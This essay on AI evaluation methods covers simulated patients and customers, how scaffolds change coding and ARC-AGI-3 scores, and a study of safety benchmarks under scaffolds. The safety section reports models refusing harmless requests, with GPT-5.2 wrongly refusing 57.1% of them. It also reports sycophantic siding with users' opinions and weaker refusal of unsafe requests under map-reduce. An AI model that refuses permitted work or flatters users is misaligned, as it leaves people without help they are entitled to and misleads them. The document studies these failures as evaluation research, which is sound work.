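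A test can withhold facts from a model without making the model ask for them. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) presents the evidence on 188 real lung cases in three fixed stages, whatever examinations the model proposes. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.30 when it worked from its own earlier conclusions and 0.88 when the researchers replaced those conclusions with specialists' lists of possible diagnoses and recommended examinations. Since the specialists' later list would usually contain the right disease, the model mainly had to choose from it. The test therefore measures how much an expert's reasoning helps the model, but gives little evidence of how much worse the model does when it has to ask for the facts.

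### Microsoft's simulated consultations

AI did much better in a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

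A Chinese technology column, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), explains that MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, the second chooses up to three tests per round, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. In one case, a patient had months of falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued a neurological explanation and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach operation and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and diagnosed scurvy.

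This design includes much of what exam questions leave out. The system has to decide which facts are worth getting, how much to spend on them and when to stop looking. It also has to revise its conclusion as results come in, which GPT-5 failed to do in the scurvy case.

The evaluators still supply much of the information. They build the simulation from past cases, so each answer comes from a finished record rather than from a patient who can't remember when the pain began. The cases are hard ones that a medical journal chose to publish, and doctors had already diagnosed them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. It stops once the system has named the disease, the point at which participants in Bean and colleagues' study lost about half of the correct suggestions.

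The doctors' working conditions affect the comparison too. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an earlier version of the system solved up to 85% of cases from the same journal. The physicians in that test solved 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The 36% in the new study is probably fairer, although these physicians were generalists working on cases they might normally refer to a specialist.

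Physicians beat the models in MedRoundsQA but lost to Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which used a newer model and a scaffold designed to stop it from settling on a diagnosis too early. Microsoft's hardest test cases also favour a system trained on text about many rare diseases. Poor questioning therefore looks like a weakness of particular models and scaffolds, which developers can reduce, and the low scores in MedRoundsQA shouldn't be taken as a limit on what AI can do. Microsoft plans to have real patients use the system at an American medical centre, which would test whether its questions also work on people who haven't read the case file.

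### Simulated customers

Customer-service agents also have to get information out of people, and evaluators often test them with simulated users. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as returning an air purifier. The agent can look up and change records in a database and has to follow the company's policies. To succeed, it must leave the database in exactly the expected state and include any information the task requires in its replies. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

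Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

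The conversations suggest why. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are three words or shorter | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and finished in eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The person answered bluntly and twice repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add bags to a booking that didn't match the trip GPT-4o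 had asked about. A simulated user that volunteers information and rarely pushes back gives the agent less to do, and Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode".

A realistic success rate doesn't prove that a simulator behaves realistically. Four of the simulators were models that their developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble in following the role. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

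Better instructions may not solve the problem either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. The share of its messages containing polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the simulator's overall resemblance to people declined. A different prompt might work better, but the trial suggests that correcting one habit can make another worse.

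The benchmark's grading program also disagrees with the people who played the customers. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The program isn't always wrong when they disagree, since a customer may be pleased because the agent broke a policy in their favour. The comparison between human and simulated conversations still holds because the same program marked both, but the 63.6% figure doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied.

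### Errors in both directions

Simulation can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks. To choose them, they ran the retail tasks five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks for each number of successful runs, from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers.

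On tasks the agent had failed in every simulated run, it succeeded in 30.8% of its conversations with American participants. On tasks it had completed in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0%. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Some of this pattern would appear by chance. Any error in a simulated rate of 0% must be an underestimate, just as any error in a rate of 100% must be an overestimate. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so it might have succeeded at a few of the "impossible" tasks in a sixth simulated run. With only three tasks at each level, the size of the error on the hardest tasks is quite uncertain.

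There may also be a more systematic cause. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study tended to succeed every time or fail every time, whereas people's results varied. If simulated customers also keep taking the same route through a task, they will repeatedly fail at tasks where some people would happen to phrase the request in a way that works, and repeatedly succeed at easier tasks where some people would get lost.

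Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The choice of tasks set the agent's average success rate with simulated users at 50%. With white American participants who spoke Standard American English, the average was 50.6%, but at individual levels of difficulty the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 11.7 points. With Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and with those aged 55 or over, 33.4%, although that last group had 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

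Together, the two studies show that an evaluator can't correct every simulated score by subtracting the 14-point difference that Zhou and colleagues found. The error depends on the task, on who the real users are, and on which model plays the customer. Changing that model can shift an agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

Simulation can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. The user was to blame in 62.2% of the human failures, often because they misunderstood something or carried out only part of the task. A team that saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's accuracy and might never find out how badly it handles a confused customer.

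Some of those human failures may not occur in real use, however. Participants had to learn somebody else's wishes from instructions and could misread them, whereas a real customer returning an air purifier already knows what they want. The human success rates may therefore be too low, and the true difference from simulation smaller than it appears. Zhou and colleagues' figure could be off in the other direction, because they kept only the conversations in which the participant had played the role properly, according to a language model. This screening would remove people who misread the instructions, but perhaps also some of the careless and impatient ones a real company has to serve.

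### Why evaluators keep using simulators

People are slow to recruit and can't repeat a conversation exactly. Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators produced around 15,000 conversations over three runs, compared with 495 from people. Time can be a bigger obstacle than money. Paying Bean and colleagues' 1,298 participants cost a little under £3,000, but collecting their answers took nearly eight weeks. That is too slow for a team that changes its agent every few days and wants to know whether the latest change broke something.

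Simulators also allow experiments that nobody could run with real patients. In MedRoundsQA, the same patient can speak like someone with little schooling or a lot. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher for the most educated version than for the least. In one example, a patient with heart failure talked about "eating too much salt", and the model diagnosed a stomach complaint. When a better-informed version of the patient mentioned swelling and rapid weight gain, the model asked the right question and identified the heart failure. The clinical facts were identical, so the difference must come from how the patient expressed them. Patients' typing errors can affect a model's advice too, but here the patient also chose which facts to emphasise.

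Simulated patients can agree with one another and still differ from real patients. Mohamed and colleagues had three different models play the patient and found that diagnostic accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. This shows that the test gives stable results, but the models could easily have agreed because all three had the same case record and followed the same rules for answering.

An unrealistic simulator can still rank agents correctly if it raises every agent's score by the same amount, such as 14 points. Neither τ-bench study shows whether the gains are equal, because each tested only one agent with real people. They may not be, because a simulated customer who volunteers everything helps an agent that never asks questions much more than one that asks good questions. Simulation may therefore narrow the difference between a weaker agent and a stronger one, or even reverse it.

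Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. With 100 human conversations, a success rate of about 64% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. That is enough to detect that a simulator has inflated the score by 14 points, but not to tell which of two agents is better if they differ by only 5.

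## Scaffolds that do part of the work

Even when the request is realistic and the model has a real person to talk to, an evaluator has to decide how much of the job to leave to the model. The scaffold, which most papers on the subject call a harness, can handle anything from reading the screen to checking the answer.

### Jobs a scaffold can take over

An agent that works from a screen has to identify what is on it before deciding what to do. A scaffold can help by turning the picture into text. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists four ways to present a simple puzzle game to a model: raw images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects, and lists of what changed after the last move. A summary already groups the coloured squares into objects, and a list of changes already shows what the last move did, so the model doesn't have to work these out itself.

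A scaffold can also search, as the ones that ranked files for the vulnerability hunts did. Without that help, the model has to choose which files to open. A scaffold can plan by splitting the job into fixed steps or roles, as MAI-DxO does with its simulated doctors. A model working alone has to set its own steps and question its first idea without being prompted. A scaffold can also send a failed command back for correction, or run the whole task several times and keep the best result. It can run a program's tests before accepting a fix, which a model might not do on its own.

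Memory is less visible but may matter most on long jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that reads files and runs commands soon exceeds that limit. Some part of the system then has to select what the model still sees.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold. The first gave the model the full conversation in order. The second shortened the results of older commands as the context window filled up, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the second version raised complete solutions from 43 (25%) to 72 (43%). It also helped three other models without retuning.

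Lewis allowed the model only 20,480 tokens, which is very little for a coding agent, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. Some of the gain may also have come from the response to stalling. Still, both versions used the same model and tasks, and the scaffold supplied no knowledge about how to fix the bugs.

### Coding scores under different scaffolds

In 2024, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with one called CodeR. The early scaffold relied on retrieval, in which a search program picks out text that seems relevant and pastes it into the model's input. OpenAI concluded that anyone assessing a model's risks must allow for improvements that others may build around the model.

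Some later studies also found large score differences between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful progress, and a change of scaffold could easily produce or hide a gain of that size.

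Controlled comparisons from the second half of 2026 mostly find smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have this time limit. The differences between scaffolds were generally small. The clearest exception was Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in mini-swe-agent and OpenCode.

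Across all the runs, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Variance is measured in squared units, so the last figure makes the scaffold's effect look smaller than it was. A result that is either success or failure has a variance of at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of the scaffolds' average scores was at most √(0.003 × 0.25), or 2.7 percentage points, and that of the models' was at most 8.2 points. By this measure, the choice of scaffold mattered about a third as much as the choice of model.

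Other comparisons broadly agree. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Token use varied far more, with one scaffold using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave four models series of requests on the same codebase. No model had a higher first-attempt success rate in any of three fuller scaffolds than in mini-swe-agent. That comparison covered only 58 series, so it could have missed gains of a few points.

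*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that no scaffold was consistently best, because one that helped one model could hurt another. It also cites a benchmark on which scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of those results came from single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The effect has probably shrunk because models can now do more of these jobs themselves. With a command line, a capable agent can search the code, try a fix and run the tests. GPT-4's retrieval scaffold allowed none of this. Comparing only scaffolds that offer a command line will therefore understate how much the model gains from having a scaffold at all.

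Some large scaffold effects may also just reflect faults in how the scaffold was connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with minimal software connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full version. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 runs, Pi and OpenCode gave agents a different version of a program from the one the grader used. This spoiled 13 attempts in which the agent had rebuilt part of the code with the wrong version. An evaluator who didn't check for such faults might conclude that the scaffold, or even the model, was poor.

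### Pokémon from text and from the screen

Games make it easier to see which parts of a task the scaffold handles. When Google's Gemini 2.5 played Pokémon, software passed the game state to the model as text. The model still had to decide where to go and how to fight, but it didn't depend on reading the screen correctly.

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed in a scaffold that relied on vision alone, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A scaffold can therefore become less necessary as models improve. The two runs used different models, so comparing them can't show how much the text had helped Gemini. "Vision-only" describes only what the model could see, so the scaffold could still have helped it in other ways, such as by keeping notes.

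OpenAI also reports that Sol, running in the company's Codex agent, beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. Codex is built for programmers, so this win is better evidence than a Pokémon win that the model can handle unfamiliar games without a scaffold built for them. But one win doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its rules

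OpenAI brought up these games because Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Each turn, an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each completed level, the foundation divides a human player's number of actions by the agent's, with a cap slightly above 1, and squares the result. An agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%.

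The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), initially excluded special scaffolds from the official leaderboard. Every model got the same short instruction and no tools. Even this was not quite a test of a bare model, because the foundation couldn't rule out tools that a provider ran behind its API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to the model.

The rule was a response to two kinds of overfitting, or building a system too closely around the test. The first is building it with knowledge of the specific games it will play. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on the 25 public games. The second is building it for games of this type in general, as a competitor called Reki partly did in the foundation's 2026 competition. According to ARC Prize, hard-coded rules in Reki's entry favoured clicks on small,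 rare-coloured shapes that looked like buttons, and stopped clicks on types of object that never reacted. Such rules can help in a game the builder has never seen, but they would be useless for fixing a bug or planning a journey.

The foundation also hired researchers to build general scaffolds around three of the games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that such scaffolds don't carry over from familiar games to unfamiliar ones.

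This conclusion seems too strong. The game with the 97.1% result was not one of the three that the researchers had worked on, so the scaffold carried over to at least one new game. The experiment better supports the conclusion that transfer is unreliable. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could play such a game through the existing interface with the right help, so the input format can't explain all of its failures.

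### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI objected that the official set-up was making its model forget. After each action, the set-up discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes before answering. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames. One level in the public set takes people about 50 actions, and an agent still learning the rules might need many more.

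OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older parts of a conversation to make room. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI uses these new settings in ChatGPT and Codex. If we treat 38.3% as the score in use, the deployment gap was 13.3 − 38.3, or −25 points, which means the official score was too low.

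The squared scoring may exaggerate the improvement. A model that completed the same levels with about 40% fewer actions would nearly triple its score. Fewer actions can't fully explain the improvement, though, because in at least one game Sol also completed all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two conditions the foundation now reports. The Standard condition uses the same minimal interface for every company's models and lets each model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter condition adds the provider's own ways of managing memory, which for OpenAI means keeping the hidden reasoning and using compaction. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6 Astra with later ones from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

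| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

The three models with published figures all score close to the maximum with the adapter, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would think the models almost equal. In the Standard condition, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by about 20 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of both.

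The reasoning setting also made little difference with the adapter. Across six settings, GPT-6 Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard condition, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard condition by 34 points. Thinking harder about each move apparently has limited benefit when the model can't carry its thoughts over to the next one. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting.

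Reporting both conditions helps only if people compare scores within the same condition. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. According to TNW, many people compared this with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard condition, and TNW did so itself. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points are the new model's gain in the Standard condition, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 came from switching to the adapter.

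### Product settings or the builder's knowledge

OpenAI thinks model comparisons should use the settings in its products, because those best match real use. A customer will never use Sol in a system that deletes its reasoning after each action, so a test that does this can't predict how the product will behave. Lewis likewise argues that evaluators should treat the model and scaffold together as the system being tested. This argument is persuasive for judging how well a product works, though OpenAI gains from any rule that raises its scores.

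ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve these games with only a minimal interface. It also doesn't want its scores to measure how much human intelligence went into a scaffold. If people tell a system which shapes to click, the score reflects their knowledge of the games as well as the model's ability to learn.

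That objection applies much more to Reki's clicking rules than to retained reasoning, because remembering an earlier thought doesn't reveal anything about a game. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure. People remember why they made their last move, so a test that discards a model's reasoning is arguably stricter with the model than with a person. Tools for running code are different because the human players had none. When ARC Prize tested Astra in a scaffold with such tools, the model wrote its own maze solver for one game and later added programs for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize counts those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

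Evaluators can't see the reasoning that the adapter carries forward, whereas they can read a model's notes in the Standard condition. Each company manages memory in its own way, so evaluators also can't tell from adapter scores whether the higher-scoring system has the better model.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a case between these extremes. Their scaffold, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% for the same model in the official set-up and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Part of the increase comes from reruns: whenever Sol scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran it again with more reasoning and kept the better result.

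Schema contains no solutions to particular games, but its builders chose a method that suits games with fixed, hidden rules. Whether it counts as legitimate help depends on what an evaluator wants the score to predict. Evaluators can settle most such cases by checking whether the product people will use includes the same scaffold, and whether the scaffold helps on tasks its builders had not seen, preferably including tasks of a different kind.

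Retained reasoning and compaction do well on both checks. They are part of ChatGPT and Codex, and they raised Astra's score on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. Lewis's results suggest that good memory handling also helps in coding. The program that replays human moves fails both checks. Reki's click rules fail the first and pass the second only if the new tasks are similar games.

For Schema, the second check is still open, because Zeng and colleagues reported results only on the public games. Those results make it hard to guess how Schema would do on other games. In its report, the foundation called the public games easier than the private ones, but its current policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones, the unpublished games it uses to test commercial models.

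*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) offers some evidence that a general scaffold can cope with unfamiliar games. Frieder's competition system ran on Codex's software and kept confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. But one selected entry also used a model that had received extra training on the agent's earlier runs, and Frieder credits the results to many choices working together. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the success came from Codex.

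Evaluators can turn the second check into an experiment. They let builders work on a few tasks, freeze the scaffold, and then run the model with and without it on those tasks and on new ones. Suppose the scaffold adds 60 points on the tasks the builders knew and 10 on new ones of equal difficulty. The extra 50 points would mostly reflect what the builders had learned about the first set. ARC Prize's experiment with three games was close to this, but two contrasting examples aren't enough to estimate the average gain on new games.

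The checks can also conflict. A scaffold that a firm tunes to its own invoices may be useless elsewhere, but a test that includes it is the right way to predict how the system will perform for that firm. Another scaffold may help on many kinds of tasks before any product includes it. The ARC-AGI-3 report says that researchers first got GPT-3 to reason step by step by adding an external scaffold, and that OpenAI later built this ability into its o1 model. A test without such a scaffold can predict the current product's performance fairly well but underestimate that of a product released a year later.

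The builders' knowledge is harder to separate from the model's ability when the model writes part of the scaffold. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that a scaffold that improves itself during play was about as efficient as a hand-made one in two games. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits from automatic changes to scaffolds on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. An evaluator can reasonably credit such changes to the system if the system makes them during the test and starts with nothing learned from those games. If the system starts with tools from earlier attempts at the same games, the evaluator is also measuring practice.

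## Safety scores from artificial questions

Scaffolds can change safety scores too. Safety benchmarks measure whether a model behaves acceptably, such as whether it avoids stereotypes or will disagree with a user. Most popular ones consist of multiple-choice questions that evaluators send straight to the model. In real use, many models work inside a scaffold, and hardly anyone gives them a list of answers to choose from. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much these differences affect the scores.

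### Six models and three scaffolds

Gringras tested six models in the versions available in February 2026: Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice. BBQ tests for social stereotypes and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third measures sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Each question describes a user with strong views and asks for an opinion, and the model scores only if it doesn't simply side with the user. The fourth combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench, and contains 375 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse and 125 that a model should refuse.

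Each model answered the questions directly and then through three scaffolds. In the first, ReAct, the model could reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the second, a multi-agent scaffold, another copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, looking mainly for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the first copy could then revise it once. The third, map-reduce, split the question into parts.

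Gringras preregistered the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the most striking one. The final set of 60,112 scored answers includes no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro, because a different Gemini model had answered those questions by mistake.

Across all the benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

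A small average change can hide larger ones. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell by about 17 points on BBQ questions whose passage contains the answer, but rose slightly on those where the correct response is that the passage doesn't contain it. The critic's warnings about bias probably made the models less likely to answer even when the passage supported an answer. Better results on TruthfulQA offset much of this loss in the average.

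### How map-reduce loses the answer options

An invented question in the style of BBQ shows how map-reduce can go wrong. A passage says that a grandmother and her grandson were ordering a taxi with a phone app, and the question is which of them found the app difficult. The options are the grandmother, the grandson, and "not enough information", which is the correct answer.

The model first reads the whole question and splits it into smaller ones, such as "What do we know about these two people?" and "Who is more likely to find a phone app difficult?" Separate calls to the same model, known as workers, then answer one small question each. A worker receives only its own question, not the original options, which include "not enough information". The second worker might reasonably answer that older people have more trouble with apps. Finally, the model receives the original question and options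 again, along with the workers' answers, and picks an option. It can still choose correctly, but one of the workers' answers now supports choosing the grandmother.

Gringras recorded the input to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Not every question had answer options. They appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks could fall sharply with map-reduce. On BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer, DeepSeek chose the stereotyped answer 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce. On TruthfulQA, the average score of the six models fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

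To find out how much the missing options mattered, Gringras reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA and gave every worker the options and an instruction to consider them. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
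| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered nearly all of Opus's loss, between 40% and 66% of the loss for three other models, and none of Llama's. The added instruction may account for some of the recovery.

The result also depends on the scaffold's design. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, has a version of map-reduce in which the workers see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that version and 28 with Gringras's.

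People rarely attach answer options to a request, so the scaffold rarely has any to lose in ordinary use, and some of the 7.3-point fall therefore comes from the test's format. But splitting a real request could lose other things, such as a parent's remark that the medicine is for a small child. Results on the refusal benchmark, which has no answer options, suggest that map-reduce can do harm in other ways. Llama refused 94.4% of the unsafe requests when it received them directly and 83.2% with map-reduce. One possible reason is that part of a dangerous request can look innocent on its own.

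The overall score on that benchmark nevertheless rose by 8.4 points with map-reduce, largely because some models refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2's wrongful refusal rate, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. The benchmark has three harmless requests for every dangerous one, so a scaffold that makes models more compliant can raise the score even if they also comply with dangerous requests more often.

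### Opposite results for Opus and Llama

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average score, from 33.8% to 34.2%. But Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Somebody who chose Opus for its 38-point lead over Llama in the direct test would find a lead of only 2.4 points in a map-reduce product.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the smaller questions that the models wrote. Opus had copied the user's politics, values or opinions into them in about half of the cases, and Llama had done so in about a quarter. Opus resisted siding with the user in 18.7% of the cases where it had copied such details, compared with 46.0% of the others. The copying is a plausible cause, but Gringras searched for it after seeing the results, and the questions that led Opus to copy the details may have been harder. DeepSeek copied them more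 often than Opus but lost only 4.2 points. Llama's score also started very low, so it had much more room to rise than to fall.

Because models move in opposite directions, a single safety score does little to help decide whether to release a product. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88. It is better to test each model in the configuration people will use.

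### Multiple choice and open answers

In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five of the models the same 220 questions with and without answer options and collected 4,400 answers. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but didn't preregister it. Two of the question sets are controls that don't measure safety. One has ten factual questions about AI models, and the other comes from MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

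| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on all three safety benchmarks were higher with open-ended answers, while scores on the knowledge exam were lower. Multiple-choice options may help a model that can recognise a right answer but not recall it, and hurt one that is drawn to a wrong answer. In a sycophancy question, one option always agrees with the user. Gringras mentions such explanations but didn't test them.

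The format also changed which model looked best. On multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 42.1%. With open answers, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 75.0%.

The experiment can't show that models are less sycophantic when they answer in their own words, because Gringras scored the two formats differently. For multiple choice, a program found the chosen option and compared it with an answer key. For open answers, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the text using separate instructions for each benchmark. Suppose a model leans towards the user's opinion but also mentions the other side. In the multiple-choice version, it has to pick one option, probably the user's, and it fails. In the open version, the judge might accept the same mixed opinion as independent. The score would then rise even though the model's opinion hadn't changed.

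Some of the drop on MMLU also came from the test itself, because a few questions referred to options that were no longer there. Excluding three such questions reduced the gap between the formats in the direct condition from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Gringras had a language model check 30 of the open answers to BBQ, and it found no cases where the judge had been too lenient. This is reassuring for BBQ, but the sample is small and the largest difference was on sycophancy. A better check would have people mark both sets of answers by the same standard. Elsewhere in the study, scoring refusals with a keyword program instead of a model judge created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

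Open answers are still the better starting point for predicting ordinary use, because they are what people normally get from a model. But an evaluator who switches to them has to show that the judge is reliable, which is much less of a problem with an answer key.

### A pipeline built with one of the tested models

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested. Small decisions about how to word a prompt or extract an answer could therefore suit the way Opus writes. If they suited its direct answers best, they would raise its score without a scaffold and exaggerate how much the score drops with one.

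Answer extraction did affect the result for Opus. The program couldn't read 0.3% of Opus's direct answers to multiple-choice questions and 5.7% of its answers with map-reduce, the highest rate for any model in any condition. The study counts unreadable answers as unsafe. Without them, Opus's loss on these benchmarks shrinks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

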